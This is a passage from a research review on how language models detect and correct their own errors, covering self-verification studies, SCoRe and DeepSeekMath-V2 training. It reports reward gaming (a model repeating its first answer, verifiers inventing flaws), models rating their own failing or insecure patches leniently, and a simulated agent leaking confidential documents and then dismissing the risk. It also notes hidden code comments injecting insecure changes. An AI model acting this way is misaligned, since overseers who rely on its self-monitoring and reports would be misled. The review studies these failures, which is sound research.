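| Wrong answers at first | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Wrong answers the model judged incorrect | 17 (56.7%) | 137 (81.5%) | 15 (10.1%) |
| Wrong answers fixed | 5 (16.7%) | 45 (26.8%) | 43 (29.1%) |
| 95% confidence interval for the share fixed | 6–35% | 20–34% | 22–37% |
| Wrong answers fixed with the model's own hint about location | 8 (26.7%) | 26 (15.5%) | 19 (12.8%) |

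The paradox depends on DeepSeek's 30 errors. If DeepSeek had fixed three more, it would have matched GPT-3.5. The confidence intervals also overlap widely.

The detection rates also mean little without false alarm rates, which Li did not measure. GPT-3.5 may have recognised far more of its errors than Claude only because it is more likely to judge any answer wrong, so these rates are weak evidence for Li's conclusion that detection doesn't predict correction.

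Leaving out the right answers also hides whether revision would help overall. DeepSeek corrected five wrong answers, so changing five of its 470 right answers to wrong ones, or about 1%, would cancel the gain. GPT-3.5 could change 13% of its right answers to wrong ones and still end up with slightly more right answers than before.

Li also writes that hints about an error's location hurt all three models, but DeepSeek fixed more errors with the hints than without them. The models generated these hints themselves, and the hints may often have been wrong, so the other two models' losses don't contradict the result Tyen and colleagues got by giving models the true locations.

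Li proposes that the paradox arises because stronger models make "deeper" errors. On this account, weaker models make many arithmetic slips, which are easy to fix on a second look, while stronger models mostly misread the problem or reason badly. When the models classified their own errors, 62% of GPT-3.5's were in calculation, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. However, only 37% of Claude's errors were in calculation, and it still fixed a slightly larger share of its errors than GPT-3.5 did. DeepSeek's percentages for the three error types (44%, 33% and 22%) also can't come from all 30 of its errors, though they would fit a sample of nine.

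A simpler explanation is that a more accurate model gets only the hardest problems wrong, so the answers it has to correct are to harder problems. Suppose GPT-3.5 missed the same 30 problems as DeepSeek and, like DeepSeek, corrected five of them. If it also corrected 40 of the 138 easier problems that only it had missed, its total would be 45 out of 168, as Li found. The two models would then be equally good at correcting their answers to the hard problems, and DeepSeek's errors need not be of a deeper kind.

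The paradox does not hold generally in the larger set of eleven models tested in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, where the rank correlation between starting accuracy on GSM8K and the share of wrong answers fixed is only 0.05. The model family seems to matter more. Llama 3 70B started at 90.7% and fixed 48% of its errors, while DeepSeek 67B started at 82.4% and fixed 4%. Pairs of models from the same family show some sign of the pattern Li describes. The stronger model fixed a smaller share of its errors in the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek and GPT pairs, but not in the Llama 3 pair.

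Both explanations predict such a decline, but comparing models on problems they all got wrong would separate the two. If stronger models make deeper errors, they should fix fewer of these shared problems. If they have simply been left with harder problems, they should fix at least as many as the weaker models do. Li did not make this comparison.

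## Reasoning models and models trained to check themselves

Most of the models discussed so far answered first and checked only when asked. Reasoning models often check their work while answering, so a separate check afterwards may help less. Developers can also train a model to find its own mistakes, and some of the best results for self-critique come from such training.

### Stronger models gain little from judging their own answers

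Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models, from 0.5B to 72B parameters, on nine question sets covering logic, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, mathematics, science, social science and common sense. They sorted the models into seven families, counting base models separately from models with further training. A model acting as verifier received a question and an answer, with instructions to act as a teacher marking a student's work, reason step by step and give a verdict. The answers came from the verifier itself, other models in its family, or models in other families.

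Verifier gain, the improvement from keeping only the answers a judge accepts, was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other model families. More accurate models were more useful as judges of other families' answers, but they gained no more from judging their own than less accurate models did. In the two strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the gain from judging their own answers was minimal.

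The false acceptance rate followed a similar pattern, with more accurate models accepting more of the wrong answers written by themselves or other models in their family, and slightly fewer of those from other families. Further training made the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models better at solving problems and less likely to reject right answers, but they also accepted more of their own mistakes and gained less from self-critique.

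Some of this contrast would appear even if a verifier judged every model's answers equally well. The example verifier from earlier produces about three times as large a gain when 60% of the answers it judges are right as when 90% are. Lu and colleagues averaged each verifier's results over all the models in other families, many of them weak, so the strongest models had much more room to improve others' results than their own.

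The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that a model accepts, so it doesn't depend on how many answers are wrong. However, a strong model can solve many of the questions that other models get wrong, which may make their errors easier for it to spot than errors on questions it failed to solve itself. Comparing its verdicts on questions that it and another model both got wrong would help to separate the difficulty of the questions from any bias toward its own work.

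These results seem to conflict with Song and colleagues' finding that the gap grows with training compute. Lu and colleagues point out that the earlier study used older models, and that the older families in their own study, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, also gained more from self-critique than the newer ones did. The choice of measure also matters, because Song and colleagues found that only the relative gap grew with compute, while verifier gain is an absolute measure.

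### Do reasoning models already catch their errors?

Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gain little from a second check because they already check while answering. Their evidence is a search for 17 phrases, such as "wait" and "I forgot", which appeared in most outputs from these models but in almost none from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

The difference is too large to dismiss, but an output counted if it contained just one of the phrases, and longer outputs are more likely to contain one. Some of the phrases, such as "mistake" and "that's not", can also appear when a model isn't checking anything.

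A direct test would be to stop a model from checking its work while it answers, then have the same model judge those answers. If the explanation is right, the answers should get worse and judging them should help more.

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried something close to the first half of this test by preventing three reasoning models from writing words such as "wait", "but", "check" and "verify". On three sets of competition mathematics problems, the outputs became 13–31% shorter, while changes in accuracy ranged from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of 6.

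If those words had marked checks that caught many errors, blocking them should have clearly lowered accuracy. But blocking the words doesn't necessarily stop the checking. In one example, Qwen3-32B still checked its work at two points. Wang and colleagues also didn't have the models judge the resulting answers, so the second half of the test remains to be done.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured what checking achieves without blocking any words. They used a language model to find each possible answer that eight reasoning models reached while working on a mathematics problem, then compared the first answer with the final one. The models spent 17–48% of their output on reasoning after the first answer, but this raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. More than 90% of the time, a possible answer was the same as the one before it.

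This makes Lu and colleagues' explanation less convincing. If a reasoning model stopped at its first answer, a separate check would have only slightly more errors to find. The explanation could still be right if models correct most of their errors before reaching a first answer.

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, examined checks on intermediate results, which a model can make before it has an answer. They used GPT-5 to classify the steps in four models' reasoning and report that about 85–95% of these checks confirmed the earlier result. The rest may still be valuable. In a solution with 20 such checks, there would be one to three corrections, and any one of those errors could have made the final answer wrong.

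Both studies also found that models check their work more on easier problems than on harder ones, where they are more likely to be wrong. Long and colleagues took advantage of this by having models skip checks that resembled earlier checks that had found no errors. This shortened outputs by up to 20% with little change in accuracy.

Reasoning models often check their work, but it is unclear whether this explains why they gain little from self-critique. They may instead be unable to recognise the remaining errors, whether or not they looked for them the first time.

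### Recovering from an inserted error

Researchers can test error detection more directly by inserting a mistake into a model's reasoning and letting the model continue. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models this way, including five that their developers had not presented as reasoning models. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a solution. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, then introduced an error, such as moving a decimal point or replacing multiplication with division, and the original model continued as if it had written the error itself.

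In one problem, Eliza's overtime rate is 1.2 times her usual rate, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B calculated an overtime rate of $15, then identified the contradiction with the problem and corrected the rate to $12. The table shows how often each model reached the right answer with and without an inserted error.

| Model | GSM8K, no error (%) | GSM8K, inserted error (%) | MATH-500, no error (%) | MATH-500, inserted error (%) |
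| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

Silver and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning amplifies an ability that models already have. Each of the two 70B models recovered on more than 40% of the GSM8K problems, which supports this conclusion. The three smallest models, however, usually failed to correct an obvious error, even on problems they could otherwise solve about 90% of the time.

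The comparison can't separate the effects of reasoning training and size, because DeepSeek-R1, with 671B parameters, is much larger than the other models. QwQ is better evidence that the training helps, since it recovered more often than models twice its size. But when it continued a solution that another model had started, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 66.4% to 24.0%. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ had learned to check its work in a particular style of writing, and that an unfamiliar opening made it less likely to do so.

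### Corrections that never appear in the reasoning

A model can also recover from an error without mentioning it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied four models that write out their reasoning before giving a separate final answer. They used GPT-5 to write faulty openings for that reasoning, with mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6. In one case, the error carried through to a conclusion of $20 in the reasoning, but the model gave the correct final answer, $18.

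On GSM8K problems with inserted errors, the three DeepSeek-R1 models tested, which have 8B to 32B parameters, gave a correct final answer without correcting the mistake in their reasoning in 55–78% of cases. They corrected the mistake in their reasoning in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected it in its reasoning 43% of the time and only in the final answer 20% of the time.

The models might have remembered the answers to these public problems, so Phan and colleagues wrote new ones, and the models still recovered. The models might also have ignored the reasoning and solved the problem again, so the researchers hid the question while the model wrote its final answer. The models still sometimes recovered, but reasoning usually repeats the numbers in a problem, so a model could redo the calculation from those without detecting the mistake.

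The models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. They reached a right final answer after wrong reasoning on at most 1.9% of all ordinary GSM8K problems, partly because wrong reasoning was itself rare. When their reasoning was wrong, they recovered 5–11% of the time, still far below the rate for inserted errors.

This is probably because researchers insert errors into problems that a model can usually solve, while its own errors tend to occur on problems it lacks the knowledge or skill to solve. A high rate of recovery from inserted errors is therefore weak evidence that a model can critique its own work.

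### An internal direction linked to critique

Phan and colleagues also looked for signs of this recovery in the models' internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each step. For 1,000 questions, they compared runs in which a model reached the right final answer after faulty reasoning with runs in which the reasoning and the answer were both right. They subtracted the average activity in the second group from that in the first and called the result a critique vector. The words this vector made more likely included "wrongly" and "Nope" for Qwen3-4B, and "Wait" and "however" for the 32B DeepSeek model.

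They then added or subtracted the vector from the models' activity while the models worked. On GSM8K problems with inserted errors, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 77% to nearly 90% with the vector added, and fell to just over 50% with it subtracted. On ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions in which people have marked the first mistake, adding the vector made all four models about 5 points better at finding the mistake.

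This is good evidence that the vector affects how models respond to errors, but part of the effect may be that models become more likely to object in general. Adding the vector sometimes made Qwen3-4B find fault with correct solutions, much as prompts that encouraged criticism made Llama 3 8B change more of its right answers. The overall balance between catching errors and accepting correct solutions still improved.

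The vector helped much less on ordinary problems. Phan and colleagues report consistent gains for all four models, but their figures are mixed. The 14B DeepSeek model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.3% to 70.3%, and several other scores didn't change. Some of the gains came from a set of 30 competition problems, where one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. The researchers suggest that a vector derived from arithmetic slips can't help when a model lacks the knowledge to solve a problem.

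### Training a model to revise its answers

Training a model on examples of checking doesn't necessarily teach it to correct errors. Kang and colleagues took long solutions in which a reasoning model had reached the same answer several times, and made six versions by cutting them off after the first time, the second time, and so on up to the sixth. They trained two smaller models on each version, keeping the total amount of text the same. The models trained on the longest version were about 4 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest, but nearly all of the improvement was in their first answers, and later checking contributed only 0.3 points.

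This may be because the examples contained few corrections to learn from. All the solutions ended with the right answer, even those cut off after their first answer.

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, found that examples of real corrections were not enough to teach a model to correct itself. They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on pairs of wrong and right answers to MATH problems. The model learned to correct the kind of mistakes in the examples, but training also changed the mistakes it made, and it became worse at correcting those.

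Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because it rewards a model for good results on its own attempts. But a model can earn the same reward by giving its best answer on the first attempt and then repeating it, and Gemini quickly learned to do this.

The researchers' method, SCoRe, discourages this in two stages. In the first, they rewarded the model for a correct second attempt while penalising it for changing how it made its first attempt. It could then score better only by learning to revise. In the second, they rewarded both attempts and added a bonus to the reward for the second:

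bonus = α × (score of second attempt − score of first attempt),

where a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and α is a positive number, ideally greater than 1. Correcting a wrong answer therefore earns extra reward, spoiling a right one brings a penalty, and repeating an answer earns no bonus. The researchers used correct answers to assign the rewards in training, but the trained model revises without them.

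The table gives results on 500 MATH problems. The last two columns are calculated from the counts that Kumar and colleagues report as shares of all problems.

| Training | First attempt right (%) | Second attempt right (%) | Wrong answers fixed (%) | Right answers broken (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the original model | 52.6 | 41.4 | 9.7 | 30.0 |
| Pairs of wrong and right answers | 52.4 | 54.2 | 11.3 | 6.9 |
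| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 14.5 | 2.3 |

On these problems, revision lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points and raised the SCoRe model's by 4.4, a difference of 15.6 points. Of that difference, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers.

On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, a different Gemini model did learn to fix more errors. After SCoRe training, revision raised its score from 52.4% to 64.6%, compared with 53.7% to 56.7% without the training. Most of the extra gain came from fixing incorrect solutions.

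### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to check its proofs

SCoRe needs problems whose answers a program can check against an answer key. Proofs have no answer key, and a model can reach a correct final answer through bad reasoning. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a verifier to judge whole proofs, then used it to train DeepSeekMath-V2 to write proofs and assess them honestly.

Before this training, the model that wrote the proofs tended to approve its own flawed work. It could improve a proof when someone else pointed out the problems, so the main obstacle was recognising them.

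To train the verifier, the researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs and had a model write solutions. Mathematicians scored a sample of these as 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The verifier had to describe any problems it found and then give its own score. Its reward was

1 − |verifier's score − mathematicians' score|,

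so a perfect match earned 1, and approving a proof with a fatal flaw earned nothing.

Because this reward depended only on the score, a verifier that correctly gave a bad proof 0 could earn full reward even if the flaws it described didn't exist. Such a verifier might be useful for choosing among proofs, but its critiques would mislead anyone who used them to repair a proof.

The researchers closed the loophole with a second verifier that judges critiques. Mathematicians rated some of the first verifier's critiques on whether the flaws were real and justified the score, and the second verifier learned to predict these ratings. The researchers then multiplied the first verifier's reward by the second's rating of its critique, so inventing flaws reduced the reward. The average rating of the first verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for proofs remained as accurate as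 before.

The second verifier supplied both the reward and these ratings, so some of the rise could come from the critic learning to write what that verifier rates highly. The result also shows that a critic can get better at explaining flaws without getting better at detecting bad proofs.

### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

The researchers next trained the model to write a proof followed by an assessment of it, in the same format as the verifier's. The reward for a correctly formatted response was

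0.76 × P + 0.24 × A × Q,

where P is the verifier's score for the proof, A measures how closely the model's own score matches the verifier's, and Q is the rating of the written assessment. If the assessment is well written (Q = 1), the rewards are as follows.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
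| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model that can't solve a problem does better by admitting it than by claiming success. It does better still by using its own assessment to find and fix flaws before it finishes, which is the behaviour the researchers wanted.

The reward encourages the model to claim success whenever it thinks its proof is more likely than not to pass, rather than only when it is nearly certain. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the verifier will give its proof 1 and a 40% chance that it will give 0. Claiming a perfect proof earns an average of 0.144 for the assessment, while admitting failure earns at most 0.096. Admitting failure earns even less if the model suspects a flaw but can't say where it is, because a vague or invented criticism lowers Q.

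As the model's proofs improved, their flaws became harder for the verifier to find. The researchers therefore ran the verifier many times on each new proof and had the second verifier check the flaws it reported. If the second verifier confirmed enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported flaws, the proof received a score of 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human scoring entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its scores agreed well with expert judgement, but any proof whose flaws both verifiers consistently miss would enter the training data as correct.

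### Results from repeated checking

The trained model can use its assessments to revise a proof over several attempts. It writes a proof and an assessment, then receives both back and tries to fix the problems it found. It stops when it gives itself a perfect score or reaches the limit on attempts. On 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the proofs improved substantially as the researchers raised that limit from one to eight. Of 32 final proofs, the one the model scored highest was better than the average.

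So this reasoning model did benefit from judging its own work after it finished. Some of the benefit came from having more space to write, since the model often correctly judged that a proof was incomplete but ran out of room to fix it in one response. The researchers also measured quality with their own verifier, which had helped to train the model.

The contest results avoid this second problem because mathematicians graded the proofs. For each contest problem, the model began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 critiques of each, or 4,096 in all. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks.

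| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two scores are at gold-medal level. The model scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

The model's proofs of the problems it fully solved passed all 64 checks, while it usually found real flaws in its proofs of the others. This comes close to the standard of reliance, under which someone can take a model's approval as a reason not to check further. But the model failed to fully solve only four contest problems, so it had few chances to approve a bad proof. Shao and colleagues also didn't compare the results with a search that used as much computation without self-critique.

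### What training in checking adds

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* separates the two kinds of training. It trained one copy of each of three small Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems and another copy only to judge its own solutions. The judging exercises contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a model couldn't succeed by approving everything. The verdicts in the table are on solutions from a separate DeepSeek model.

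| Model | Verdicts right before training (%) | Verdicts right after training to solve (%) | Verdicts right after training to judge (%) | Problems solved after training to solve (%) | Problems solved after training to judge (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 20.2 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 38.9 | 38.4 |

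Models trained to judge solutions became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. Their solutions also became much shorter, by about three-quarters in the 7B model. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* attributes the shorter solutions to models checking their work only when they have reason to, rather than by rote.

The advantage of training to judge over training to solve problems shrinks with model size when models judge other models' solutions. In the 7B model, training to solve problems improved verdicts almost as much as training to judge did. The study tested only three sizes, all small, so it is unclear whether large models would gain anything from the extra training to judge.

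Better judgement brought a modest practical benefit. When the 1.5B model wrote many answers to each problem, the researchers chose among them by majority vote, either with or without the model's verdicts on the answers. Before training, using the verdicts made almost no difference on three sets of problems and lowered the score by 3.6 points on a fourth. After the model was trained to judge, using them raised the score by 1.2 to 3.4 points on three sets and did not lower it on the fourth.

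### Separate checks in research systems

Systems for research mathematics in 2026 still check proofs in a separate step, even though the reasoning models they use already check their work while answering. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes an earlier system that used models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 and repeatedly checked and refined its solutions. It solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems, far more than the same models solved without this process. The paper also reports that Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system with a generator, verifier and reviser, solved six of the ten research problems in the FirstProof test.

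These results are consistent with the small gains that Lu and colleagues measured. Their verifiers judged each answer once, and most of the questions had short answers. A research system can check a long proof many times and use specific criticisms to identify what to repair. It also uses much more computation than a single attempt, which could account for some of the improvement.

In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), Google researchers trained a version of the Gemini Deep Think reasoning model on additional mathematical reasoning and theorem-proving data, then put its output through a long series of verification steps. Human experts also checked the results.

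*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, in which one agent proposes errors in a proof and another decides whether they are real. Like the second verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2, the second agent guards against invented flaws.

*QED* provides some of the best evidence on how reliable such a check can be. It separates the prover from the verifier because the two fell into circular reasoning when they shared the same working text. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, the system produced 214 proofs and accepted 17, all of which were correct.

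If most of the 197 rejected proofs were wrong, the verifier's false acceptance rate was very low. But 17 correct proofs aren't enough to establish that the proofs it accepts are almost always correct. Even if 16% of accepted proofs were wrong, a sample of 17 independent ones would contain no errors about 5% of the time. The result also doesn't show how many correct proofs the verifier rejected.

A missed error does more harm when later work depends on it. *Turing Agent* (2026) notes that two recent systems, Danus and Ansatz, accept intermediate claims after review by a language model instead of a formal proof checker, which verifies every step by fixed rules. Both systems store accepted claims for use in later proofs, so a single false claim that passes review can undermine many of those proofs.

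## Judging one's own work and judging someone else's

Lu and colleagues found that models gain less from judging their own answers than from judging other models' answers, but their comparison doesn't show why. A model can miss an error in its own work for at least three reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

Suppose a model writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney, then approves the answer. One possible explanation is missing knowledge, where the model never learned what the capital is and so has nothing to check the answer against. Another is a shared error, where the model learned that the capital is Sydney and so makes the same mistake when checking the answer as when writing it. A third is leniency, where the model can tell that Sydney is wrong, and would object if a user wrote it, but lets it pass in its own answer.

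An experimenter can isolate leniency by keeping the judge and the answer the same and changing only whether the answer appears as the model's own. Missing knowledge and shared errors should affect both cases equally, so any difference must come from the presentation. Asking the same question many times can reveal shared errors, because a model that has learned the wrong capital will keep naming it, while a model that is guessing will tend to give several answers. The experimenter can find missing knowledge by testing separately whether the model has the fact, as Calderon and colleagues did with facts from Wikipedia. Shared errors and missing knowledge are hard to separate completely, because a model that knows only one Australian city may guess Sydney every time.

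### The same error in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested 14 open models without extended reasoning by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and Tsui inserts "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue.

The test used 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school word problems with an error that GPT-4.1 had added to the solution, and 448 harder mathematics problems with errors that language models had actually made. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer, averaged over all 14 models.

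| Questions | Error in the user's message (%) | Error in the model's reply (%) | Error in the model's reply, followed by "Wait" (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| School word problems | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (success with the error in the reply) / (success with the error in the user's message).

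Tsui's measure of the blind spot is 0% if the position of the error makes no difference and 100% if the model never recovers from an error in its own reply. The average was 64.5%. Tsui describes the blind spot as consistent across model families and sizes, but on the trivial questions Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its reply and Qwen3 32B from 0.4%.

Missing knowledge can't explain the gap, since the models could answer most of the questions when the error came from the user. But the two versions differ in the error's position in the conversation as well as its apparent author. A model that receives an error from the user starts a new reply and can solve the problem directly. When the error is in the model's own reply, that reply already contains an answer and appears finished, and the model often stops there. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect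 of the writer's role from that of the text's position.

When Tsui added "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average, which suggests that much of it comes from models failing to start a check at all. The error was still in the model's own reply, so a favourable view of its own work can't have been the main obstacle. However, every answer in this test was wrong, so the results can't show how many right answers the same prompt would turn into wrong ones.

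### Where the blind spot comes from

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples used to train models to follow instructions. In five widely used collections, at least three-quarters of the examples contained no words such as "wait", "but" or "however". People who write model answers usually leave out their false starts, so models trained on those answers get few examples of someone correcting a mistake. In two large collections of text written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other.

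To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. More than 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematics problems, so it seems to have learned to check its work rather than learned more mathematics. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Qwen3 32B can run with its reasoning on or off, and its average success rate with errors in its own reply was 4.5% with reasoning off, 79.3% when Tsui added "Wait", and 89.4% with reasoning on.

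Tsui also found a sign of the two roles in models' internal activity. He compared the average activity after an error in the user's message with the average after the same error in the model's reply. The difference between them gives a direction, much like Phan and colleagues' critique vector. Shifting Llama 3.1 8B along this direction, towards its state after a user's error, raised its success on the word problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. The model still did better, at 65.2%, when the error really was in the user's message.

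Adding "Wait" hardly moved the model along this direction, so it appears to work through a different mechanism. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) disputes the importance of that mechanism, arguing that the word is incidental and that the role the text appears under matters most.

### How many of a model's own mistakes this explains

Tsui tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on their own mistakes instead of inserted ones. Tsui took wrong answers that the models had given and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's message. The models then reached the right answer only 4.3–10.8% of the time.

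Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. It may be slightly too high to be a lower bound, because a new reply is also a new attempt at the problem and sometimes succeeds by luck. Even when the work was presented as someone else's, the models left about nine in ten of these errors uncorrected. For small models, then, most uncorrected mistakes probably come from missing knowledge or shared errors, and the 64.5% figure is a poor guide to how many mistakes a change of presentation would fix in ordinary use.

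### Rating one's own actions

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for explicit ratings, which Tsui did not do. It compared three ways of presenting the same kind of work. In the baseline, the work appears in the user's message in a new conversation. In the "previous turn" format, it appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model produces the work and rates it in a single reply.

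One test used software problems from SWE-bench, chosen because a weaker model had failed to solve them. Each model wrote a patch, meaning a change to the code, and rated how likely it was to be correct. The researchers then ran the project's tests to see whether the patch worked. The ratings separated passing from failing patches with an AUROC of 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn format, and 0.89 in the same-turn format. This means a failing patch would outrank a passing one about 1% of the time in a new conversation, and 8% or 11% of the time when the model rated the patch as its own.

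The models raised their ratings of their own work more for failing patches than for passing ones, so they became worse at telling the two apart as well as more lenient. Uniform leniency would not have changed the AUROC, because adding two points to every rating keeps the ratings in the same order.

The baseline of 0.99 is much higher than the AUROC of 0.79 from Iyengar's data on similar software problems. The patches in this test may therefore have been unusually easy to judge, and the drop could be larger or smaller on other code.

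In a second test, the researchers hid comments in the code, disguised as instructions from its maintainers, that led the models to write insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it was presented as the model's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 leaked confidential documents by email. It sometimes rated the risk of the leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. The opposite pattern also occurred, but five to ten times less often.

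### What triggers the bias

Telling a model who wrote the work makes little difference to its rating. In a new conversation, Khullar and colleagues told the model that either it or another model had written an insecure patch. This usually moved the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Asking a model to treat its own work as a stranger's is therefore unlikely to help if the work stays where it was in the conversation.

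When the researchers inserted another model's patch as the judge's own earlier reply, the bias often disappeared. It was strongest when the judge really had written the patch, which suggests that models recognise their own work in some way. But in 200 computer-use scenarios, such as phishing emails and fake virus warnings, the bias did appear with actions the judge had not chosen. Developers who have a model monitor its own actions can therefore overestimate how well it does so if they test it on other models' work.

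Giving Claude Sonnet 4 a larger reasoning budget had no consistent effect on the bias. Tsui found that reasoning models have almost no blind spot, but that experiment measured something different. Tsui's models had to recover from an inserted error, usually on a problem they could solve, and a habit of rechecking was often enough. Khullar and colleagues asked directly for a judgement, so every model had already been told to check the work, which was usually its own.

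*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) offers a different explanation for apparent leniency, which is that persuasive reasoning misleads a judge no matter who wrote it. Models that judged an answer straight after writing it approved answers at about the same rate as when they acted as outside judges and could see the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning changed the approval rate significantly. This can't fully explain the results on code, because Khullar and colleagues still found the bias after removing the reasoning.

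### Errors that a model repeats

Moving work to a new conversation can't help if the model makes the same mistake there. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such cases by sampling 15 extra answers to each question that a model had answered wrongly. They classed the mistake as a self-consistent error if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer, and as an inconsistent error if any differed.

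In tests on trivia and science questions, inconsistent errors became much rarer as Qwen2.5 models grew from 3B to 72B parameters and Llama models from 1B to 70B, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Larger models therefore make fewer of the errors that are easiest to notice, and a larger share of their remaining errors are ones they repeat every time.

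Larger models don't necessarily keep the same wrong beliefs as smaller ones. A larger model may correct some self-consistent errors but settle on one wrong answer to questions where a smaller model's guesses varied, which would leave the total number of self-consistent errors unchanged. Some of the errors may also be mistakes in the answer key, which scaling would not remove. Such mistakes are unlikely to account for most of the errors, because different models should then agree on the supposedly wrong answer, and Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors that Qwen2.5 14B made.

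Tan and colleagues then compared ways of detecting the two kinds of error. The table gives the AUROC for each, averaged over the two sets of questions and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability the model gave its answer | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.88 | 0.46 |
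| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same, plus a classifier trained on a second model's activity | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Among methods that require no training, agreement among repeated answers works best on inconsistent errors, but it does slightly worse than chance on self-consistent ones. The poor result on self-consistent errors is nearly true by definition, since the researchers selected those errors for their agreement. The drop in self-critique's score, from 0.79 to 0.66, is more informative because the selection did not guarantee it.

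Even when a model gave the same wrong answer every time, its self-critique still detected the error better than chance. Part of this may only reflect a sense of which questions are hard, since the AUROC pools answers to different questions. The second model's activity improved error detection for every model tested, which fits with how rarely two models made the same mistakes.

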